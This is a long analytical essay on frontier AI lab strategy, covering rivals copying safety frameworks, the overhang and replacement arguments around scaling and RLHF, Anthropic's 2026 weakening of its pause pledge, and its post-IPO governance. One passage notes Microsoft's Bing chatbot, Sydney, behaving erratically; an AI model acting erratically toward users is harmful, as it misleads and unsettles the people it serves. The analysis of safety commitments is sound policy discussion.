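Anthropic's leaders have a theory, which they call a race to the top, in which it is good for competitors to respond. When a leading company adopts a careful practice, customers, recruits and officials come to expect it, and rivals copy it to avoid looking worse. OpenAI's argument depended on Google carrying on as before, while this theory depends on rivals copying the safeguards at least as eagerly as the products.

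The clearest success is the published safety policy. In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing it to test models for dangerous capabilities and to tighten its safeguards as those capabilities appeared. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. In February 2025 Meta published its policy and xAI published a draft. Later that year California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

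Anthropic published its scaling policy first, and the companies' policies resemble one another closely enough that copying is a reasonable explanation. But there were other causes. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and an outside research group had developed the idea of a scaling policy and taken it to several laboratories. Anthropic's leaders also cite interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a field that rivals took up after them. Anthropic's credit for that is more doubtful, because Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability work, had done such work earlier at Google and OpenAI.

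Rivals have not copied the practices that require the most sacrifice. No other leading laboratory has set up anything like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave competitors a chance to copy its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece sympathetic to Anthropic, points out that competitors, above all OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not, while Musk promised "patriotic" support.

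The copied policies also make exceptions based on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause letting it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and meets some other conditions. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider whether similar models with few protections are already available, since its own release would then add little risk. In 2026 Anthropic itself weakened its pledge to pause. These clauses are reasonable for a company that doubts its restraint alone would achieve anything. But they work against a race to the top, because they let the least careful competitor lower the standard for the rest.

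So far the theory has worked for practices that companies can adopt without losing much time or money. They have some value, since a published policy gives staff, journalists and regulators a text to judge a company by, and California's legislators could build on existing documents. But these benefits fall well short of offsetting the effect of another strong competitor on everyone's speed.

### The case for competition

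Defenders of OpenAI's founding can accept that rivals responded and still prefer the result to Google being the only company at the frontier. Google let DeepMind's ethics board lapse and later dropped its own rule against weapons work. Without rivals at the frontier, it could also have kept secret how capable its models were. The founders' fear of concentrated power was reasonable, and at least five or six laboratories now share the frontier.

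Competition also let Dario Amodei and his colleagues leave OpenAI and keep working at the frontier on terms they preferred, which would have been much harder with a single dominant company. Rivals have a motive to find faults in one another's products, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. The open models that Epoch AI tracked let anyone with a good home computer run capable systems. This is close to what OpenAI's founders asked for in 2015, although much of it came from other companies.

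The Pentagon dispute supports both sides of the argument about competition. If the only developer had agreed to the military's terms, the public would have heard much less about what was at stake. If the only developer had refused, the refusal would have had a real effect, because the military could not have gone to a competitor. A person's view of competition therefore depends partly on which company they imagine as the only developer, and the founders of 2015 were imagining Google, which they distrusted.

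It also depends on which danger worries them more. Competition is a fairly good defence against one group using AI to dominate everyone else, but it does little to prevent an accident with a system that no one can control, and a short lead over rivals makes it harder for a developer to stop and check its work. Brockman acknowledged this in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same message he asked for custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

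The comparison with a single dominant developer may be too kind to OpenAI's founders, because a monopoly was not the only alternative in 2015. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were presenting research at the main conferences, and Brockman's list of salaries shows that Google had to compete with Facebook for staff. Without OpenAI, Google might well have faced competition from companies that said much less about safety. That weakens the claim that only OpenAI could prevent a monopoly, and makes it harder to blame OpenAI for all of the race that followed.

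## Expecting the field to move just as fast without you

The replacement premise is that others would have done the same thing at about the same time, so the decision barely speeds up AI. If other companies would have competed with Google anyway, for example, OpenAI's founders did little to make advanced AI arrive sooner. Altman relied on a claim of this kind in 2015, when he wrote that AI was "going to happen anyway". People who worried about AI have since used the premise many times to defend work that made AI more capable.

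The weak form of this premise is that someone else would do the work anyway, so holding back achieves nothing. The strong form is that holding back does harm because it lets an overhang build up, meaning a stock of available resources, such as chips, money or known techniques, that somebody could suddenly put to use. Using up the stock while AI is still weak is supposed to slow progress later, when slowness matters most.

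Foresters reason similarly when they burn off undergrowth in small fires to prevent a big one. This works because the small fires don't make the undergrowth grow back much faster, which would add fuel for the next big fire.

### Two paths to the same capability

The overhang argument depends on a comparison between starting now and waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chips available for the largest training run double every year, from 1 unit today to 32 units in five years. A model trained on 32 units is dangerous, and one trained on 8 units is close enough to dangerous that researchers can learn a lot from it.

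If developers start now, they use all the available chips every year. If they wait, they use 1 unit for four years, then realise what they are missing and catch up within a year. The argument usually leaves out the possibility shown in the table's last column, where early success attracts investors, who pay for more chip factories, and the supply triples each year instead of doubling.

| | Start now, fixed supply | Wait, then catch up | Start now, supply responds |
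|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Year 3 | 8 | 1 | 27 |
| Year 4 | 16 | 1 | 81 |
| Year 5 | 32 | 32 | 243 |
| **Dangerous model arrives after** | 5 years | 5 years | 3 years 2 months |
| **Time between 8 and 32 units** | 24 months | 5 months | 15 months |

If the supply is fixed, starting now is clearly better than waiting, because the dangerous model arrives at the same time either way and researchers get 24 months with near-dangerous models instead of five. If the supply responds, starting now makes the dangerous model arrive 22 months sooner. Researchers still get 10 more months with near-dangerous models than they would after waiting, but they lose about 32 months of earlier work. Starting now is then worthwhile only if a month with near-dangerous models is worth more than three months without them.

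So an overhang alone doesn't show that acting early slows things down later. Several other conditions have to hold:

- When AI becomes dangerous, something other than the resource being added now must limit the pace.
- Acting early must not loosen that limit, for instance by attracting money or people.
- Without the early action, somebody would have used the stock suddenly. Gradual use would leave no jump to prevent.
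- Time with advanced systems must be valuable enough to make up for the time lost before they arrive.

### Larger models and human feedback

People discussed overhangs at least as early as 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI might advance. At first the idea was only a background consideration. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how some researchers came to use it as a reason to make rapid progress themselves.

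His main example is language models, which learn to predict text. Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger ones, arguing in part that safety research needed stronger models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted one good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on 10,000 graphics processors.

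Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and argued for language models there. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the game-playing agents the company preferred, so speeding up their development would be good for safety.

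The other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, began this work at OpenAI in 2017 with Amodei as his manager. He wanted to teach AI systems what people approve of, then build methods for tasks that people find hard to judge.

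By 2022 there were three chatbots based on these methods. OpenAI had ChatGPT, DeepMind had Sparrow, whose development Irving led, and Anthropic had Claude, which it had not yet released. Safety-minded researchers had worked on all of them. Ngo doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified its launch, but he expects they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. Many of the people who might have done so were also worried about AI and could have made the same argument.

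### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work from 2017 to 2020. His main argument for its value was that the harder problems of controlling AI are difficult to work on before someone has put a basic solution into practice, because until then researchers can't see how it fails. This argument did not depend on whether others would have done the work without him.

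Christiano also used both forms of the replacement premise. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, and that as it became more important it was "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would develop it. He also argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed. He preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a company that spent $1 billion could soon spend ten times as much, while one that spent $10 billion would have less room to do so.

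He guessed that he was among the 100 people who did the most to accelerate AI in that period, but not the top ten. He estimated his effect at a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He said that losing a week in 2018 did not matter much, because so little work on reducing risk was happening then.

The same post contains some evidence against the weak form of the premise. Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements and weren't interested. If so, few others would have started when he did. His claim that RLHF was going to happen anyway is more plausible for 2022, when companies wanted to sell chatbots, than for 2017.

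In the discussion under the post, one critic objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect this way. That is a fair reply, but it applies to harms as well. If starting RLHF in 2017 gave safety researchers useful years with it, it may also have given companies a chatbot they could sell sooner. Defenders of the 2017 grant to OpenAI had a similar difficulty when they argued that the money made little difference.

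### What the InstructGPT comparison shows

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on written examples of good conversations. He argued that most of its success came from its ease of use and from how few people had noticed the progress since GPT-3. Ngo rejects this, and his strongest evidence is a result from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds, citing a figure in the research paper, that the larger model had also learned from written examples.

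That addition appears to be a mistake. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used a 175-billion-parameter model trained on written examples as the baseline for all the others, but the model that lost to the small InstructGPT was plain GPT-3. InstructGPT was also trained on written examples, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of ratings. It shows that ratings and examples together could make up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, but not that examples alone would have fallen short.

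Other results in the same paper suggest that simpler substitutes could provide part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). When the researchers added a few examples of the task to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71% (±4 points). Since 50% would mean no preference, the examples removed about two-fifths of InstructGPT's advantage without further training.

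Ngo also reports that the researcher Beth Barnes thinks the size comparison is probably inflated, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of its own raters. Ngo later accepted that this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He said his main complaint was that Christiano had helped write a paper claiming large effects for RLHF and then left the result out of his defence.

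Two other comparisons are also messy. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically, and critics took this as a preview of a chatbot without RLHF. But the claim that Sydney was trained without RLHF began as an outsider's guess. Christiano instead compared two OpenAI models, one trained with full RLHF and one without, and called the difference modest. But the second model was trained on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so it also used a kind of human feedback.

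Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had less reason than Ngo or Christiano to take sides. In a remark about Sparrow that Ngo quotes, he said he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This suggests that RLHF mattered more than Christiano allowed, and that Hassabis would not have backed it without a team that believed in it.

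### Whether anything limits the pace

The overhang argument depends on a limit to AI progress. Ngo's broader criticism is that people chose an input to progress that they wanted to speed up and assumed, often without saying so, that something else would hold progress back. He calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps". In his account, the limiting factor is always whatever safety-minded people haven't yet decided to work on, so it shrinks as they find reasons to work on more things.

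Christiano wanted more early investment in language models because he assumed it would leave fewer easy gains for later. Altman told colleagues in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the chip overhang. He later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would loosen the limit on chip supply that his argument had relied on. Others worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas, or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project.

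Ngo also says that Situational Awareness, an investment fund, put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. A reader objected that the fund's managers were not really safety people. Another replied that its research director is Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model in which developers cut corners to win.

Most of these people relied on different limits, so few of them contradicted themselves as Altman did, but their arguments can still fail together. If one person speeds up algorithms because chips are scarce, and another speeds up chips because algorithms are the limit, each weakens the limit the other is counting on to slow progress.

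The strongest candidate for a fixed limit was the supply of chips, because new factories take years to build. Ngo thinks recent investment has weakened the case for this. He repeats two figures from other writers: AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas production. The 39% is a share of growth, and growth is much smaller than the whole economy. American companies also import many of their chips, which reduces the investment's effect on GDP.

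The trend in spending is better evidence than either figure. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned 2026 capital spending 77% above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of this money goes to AI, and when chip factories are already full, some of the extra spending only raises prices. One reader of Ngo's post thought that manufacturers had reached this point. Chip supply may therefore be a real limit over a year or so, but the overhang argument of 2017 to 2020 depended on that limit lasting much longer, through a boom that language models themselves set off.

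Waiting also builds up less of an overhang than the argument suggests. Another reader, who used to find the overhang argument very convincing, wrote that four more years of chip improvements would not have made the later boom much faster. If chip performance doubles every two years, it quadruples in four. But most of the growth in training runs has come from companies' willingness to spend more, which depends on how impressed they are by existing AI.

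A reader offered a more careful defence, saying that Ngo had misread the claim. The reader wrote that everyone agreed early work makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but that fewer chips would then exist at each level of capability, so progress from that level onwards would be slower. This fits the first and second columns of the table above. The reader accepted that the argument weakens if impressive early systems attract more investment in hardware, as in the third column.

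The disagreement now extends to what happens if AI systems take over much of AI research and improve the software without needing more chips, so that chips limit the pace much less. Ngo doesn't expect this, but notes that several people who made overhang arguments, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously. The defenders answer that such a process would still run more slowly on fewer chips. But if early excitement paid for many more chips, the process would have more to run on. Sam Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard to check, still found most of Christiano's case for RLHF sound, but thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

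### How to estimate replacement

Judging whether someone else would have done the work means estimating how many others could have, how many of them wanted to, and how much later they would have finished. These estimates vary widely between decisions. The delays in the table are rough judgements.

| Decision | Others who could have done it | Signs that they wanted to | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
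| Scaling up language models, 2018–2020 | Google and DeepMind | Weak: DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-2 | A year or more |
| Training them on human feedback, 2017–2022 | Other OpenAI teams, DeepMind | Weak at first, stronger once companies wanted chatbots | Months to two years |
| Releasing a chatbot, November 2022 | Anthropic, DeepMind | Mixed: Anthropic had one and held it back | Months |
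| Building a leading model, 2025 | At least six companies | Strong | Weeks |

By 2024 and 2025 the premise was much closer to the truth than it had been in 2017. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's series of posts, uses Epoch AI's index to show how close the laboratories were. In July 2024 a freely available model from Meta scored one point below Anthropic's best. A year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. But many of these competitors joined or expanded after ChatGPT showed how much money such models could make, so the belief that someone else would do it anyway became truer partly because people acted on it.

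Cases where somebody held back give some direct evidence. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew of chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it reason step by step, more than a year before it became widely known. She didn't publicise it much because she was concerned about speeding up AI. Others found the technique anyway, so her restraint could not have delayed it by much more than a year. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 gained even less time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT within months.

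An example shows how to turn such guesses into a delay. Laboratory A can release a new kind of AI product today, and its staff ask what would happen if they didn't. They think there is a 50% chance that Laboratory B would release something similar in 6 months. If B doesn't, they think there is a 50% chance that Laboratory C will in 12 months. If neither does, they expect the product to appear after 24 months.

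- B releases it: 50% × 6 months = 3 months
- C releases it: 25% × 12 months = 3 months
- Neither does: 25% × 24 months = 6 months

The expected delay is 12 months. A's staff could truthfully say that a competitor would probably step in and that the most likely delay is six months. But six months is only half the expected delay, because it leaves out the one-in-four chance that nobody steps in soon.

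Delaying one product delays dangerous AI by less, because other work continues. Christiano thought that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, people would probably have realised how good language models were when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks later. He also estimated that skipping the release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. These guesses imply that 7% to 27% of a product delay carries over to powerful AI. For Laboratory A, a 12-month product delay would delay powerful AI by roughly one to three months.

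Christiano made this estimate in an argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka thought ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano first found this implausible, but accepted it once he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, making the increase 2% to 5%. He estimated this would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. Habryka thought each of those dollars would have three to five times the effect of the average dollar, because more of the money would go directly into building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more.

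They also disagreed about who the replacement would have been. Habryka pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had started its own RLHF work except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have turned to RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI.

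If Schulman could be persuaded, his decision was not independent of Christiano's, which changes the expected delay. Suppose Laboratory B's staff share A's worries and find the same arguments convincing. If A's staff decide to hold back for good reasons, B's probably will too. That leaves only C, and the expected delay rises to 50% × 12 + 50% × 24 = 18 months. If B's staff assume that A will release its product, they will conclude that their own speeds up nothing.

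People can each have a small effect while the group has a large one. If 100 people each brought powerful AI forward by four days, as Christiano guessed he had, together they would have brought it forward by more than a year. This sum is crude, because some people did much more than others and some of their work overlapped. One reader who thought Ngo was exaggerating in his post estimated that the whole safety community could have sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months. Even 12 months would be a long time to anyone who thinks the world is unprepared.

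### The conflict with the rival premise

The argument for founding OpenAI assumed both that the field would move just as fast without it (the replacement premise) and that competitors would not change course in response (the rival premise). These premises are hard to reconcile. If Google speeds up because of OpenAI, it would have moved more slowly without OpenAI, and OpenAI has made AI arrive sooner.

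Both premises can be true if Google is already going as fast as it can. In that case, nobody can provoke it into going faster, and a new laboratory barely changes the pace. But then a nonprofit with a fraction of Google's money could hardly have become a counterweight to it.

Google turned out to be moving fairly slowly. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, but the company at first chose not to scale those models up aggressively. Ngo quotes a passage in which Sebastian Mallaby writes that a race had begun "without DeepMind even realizing it" until Irving arrived from OpenAI. Google as a whole made its big push only after ChatGPT.

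Google would probably have made the same push later without OpenAI, as OpenAI's defenders can say. The replacement premise then depends on timing. If Google would have made the push on its own two years later, OpenAI brought it forward by two years. OpenAI can't call the push both inevitable and a response to its product without saying how much later it would otherwise have come.

Anthropic's argument has a similar problem. Its founders assumed that others would build frontier models regardless, yet they count it in Anthropic's favour that rivals copied its safety policy. Companies that watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its policies also watch its products, so if Anthropic takes credit for some of their safety policies, it should also accept some responsibility for how fast they move. A reader of Ngo's post called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects of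 one's actions while treating the bad effects as things that would have happened anyway.

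## Expecting an organisation to keep costly pledges: Anthropic and OpenAI's Charter

Anthropic's founders could answer the charge that they sped up the AI race by arguing that a careful company does less harm than whichever company would otherwise take its place. That argument depends on Anthropic staying careful even when caution hurts its business. In 2023 the company promised in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safer project that was closer to building AGI. Both companies made these promises to themselves, so no outsider could enforce them.

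### The founding argument

The case for founding Anthropic rests on three premises:

- Serious safety research needs the most capable models, because weaker ones lack the abilities that make AI dangerous.
- Such models cost billions of dollars, which a company can raise only by selling products and attracting investors.
- The need for revenue will not lead the company to relax its safety commitments.

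If all of these are true, a careful company should join the leaders and use its sales to pay for safety research.

Anthropic's founders did not take the premise about revenue for granted, and they made the company a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which rivals later imitated.

They seem to have given less thought to whether the premises fit together. If safety research depends on staying at the frontier, any pause long enough to lose the frontier also damages safety research. Anthropic would then always have both a safety reason and a commercial reason not to pause, and its leaders could sincerely give the safety reason.

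### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3 deals mainly with models that could help people of modest means and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outgrow the safeguards.

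Each later version made more allowance for what competitors do.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Allowance for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0 (September 2023)** | Pause training of more powerful models | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| **2.0 (October 2024)** | Do not train or deploy the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
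| **3.0 (February 2026)** | Report the risks and the reasons for going ahead, and delay only in some circumstances | The position and conduct of competitors decide whether the promise to delay applies |

The earlier allowances were in a footnote. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

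Anthropic contributed to the misunderstanding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post explaining the new version, an Anthropic employee accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic staff had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times and had invited people to hold the company to it.

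The image comes from Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because he had ordered them to ignore him until the ship was past. Anthropic's own board approves changes to the policy, so the company could release itself from its pledges at any time.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, led its development. The main changes were these:

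- Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It now lists what it will do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to carrying out the industry list alone.
- Protection against the theft of models by state-backed hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, moved to the industry list. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.
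- Anthropic removed an earlier warning point for AI that does AI research. The old policy required a case that risks were acceptable once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.
- Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as public but not as hard commitments.

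Williams and Freund say the main change is in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay, both about models that pass the new research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

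Neither promise covers the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Since leads now tend to last only weeks, clear evidence that nobody else is close will be rare. The promise that depends on rivals' safeguards is also hard to trigger. If five competitors are near the threshold and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to show strong safeguards, the probability that all five can is about 17%.

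### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons based on two and a half years of using the policy. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By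 the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and no single company might be able to implement the strictest safeguards. RAND describes its Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response.

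The argument about total risk depends on how much Anthropic's research reduces the risk from its rivals, which Anthropic does not estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and four less careful rivals add 2 points each, for a total of 9. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls to 8. If it stays at the frontier and its research takes half a point off each rival's risk, the total is 7, so a pause would be more dangerous. If the research takes off only a tenth of a point, the total is 8.6 and a pause is the better choice. The two choices are equal at a quarter of a point.

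A careless rival alone does not justify Anthropic continuing to develop new models. The help its research gives other companies must also outweigh the danger its own models add. Its presence may make rivals hurry, and its research would then have to help more. A pause would not end that research immediately, because Anthropic could keep studying the models it already had.

### What critics made of the change

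In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with building the ASL-3 safeguards and prompting laws in California and New York. But he thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it considered reasonable. He also complained that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

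Williams and Freund began with a similar view but softened it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which Anthropic believed would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

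Their preference is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause. Someone who doubts that safety research needs the latest models would object less to keeping the pledge and pausing. Williams and Freund themselves note that a pause would have been a believable signal of danger and might have pushed governments or rivals to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic says the danger is too high but that it is going ahead anyway would get much less attention.

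They also listed inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. They wrote that if regulation is the only solution to the problem Anthropic describes, the company should campaign harder for it. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic, since it sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact.

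The change lost Anthropic some of that trust, though some people had little to lose. In a discussion of thezvi's post on LessWrong, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued over a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. People who had believed in it could reasonably trust Anthropic's later promises less, including those in version 3.0.

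### Restraint without a promise

Anthropic has still stopped some work for safety reasons since then. Its post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon penalised it for them.

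Anthropic gave something up by taking these actions, and version 3.0 contains no general promise to pause that would have required them. They are good evidence that its leaders care about safety beyond their written commitments. But the pauses affected only part of the training and lasted weeks, and the company could lose a defence contract and still train its next model. None of these actions threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier, so they don't show what it would do if stopping meant falling behind.

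Anthropic has been fairly open about which steps it would take alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". A few weeks later, thezvi read the company's prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others did, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

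Anthropic's cloud commitments have also made a long pause more expensive. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, counted around $450 billion in cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with about $35 billion in revenue in the 12 months to September 2026. If a pause reduced sales, Anthropic would still owe most of these payments.

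But Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to make those payments for two or three years, so a pause of a few months would not bankrupt it. The stronger pressure comes from its belief, which thezvi also found in the prospectus, that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

### The trust, the founders and the share sale

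When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic divides power between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and, since its first public sale of shares in November 2026, a company called Founder LLC.

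The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted three trustees in 2026, out of the five the structure provides for. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well.

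Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, registered the shares for sale and described the new voting arrangement. Founder LLC holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Its seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The Class A shares sold to the public carry the remaining 49.9%. Google and Amazon get Class N shares, which carry no votes on general matters.

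Each founder was offering 3,378,378 shares in the sale, about 1.4% of their holding, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each would keep about 3.2% of the Class A shares, carrying 1.6% of all votes. If the seven founders vote these shares the same way as the Class F share, they would control about 61% of all votes.

The new board has seven seats:

- Shareholders elect three directors, and Founder LLC's majority settles the result. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these seats.
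- The trust elects three directors and can remove them.
- The trust nominates the seventh director, whose vote could break a tie. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal, and that the founders will probably control this committee.

According to a Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on a committee that can help limit that power.

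The trust can count on only three of the board's seven votes. It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. To remove Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes, it would need the support of three directors who agreed with it and of a seventh director whom the founders' committee had accepted.

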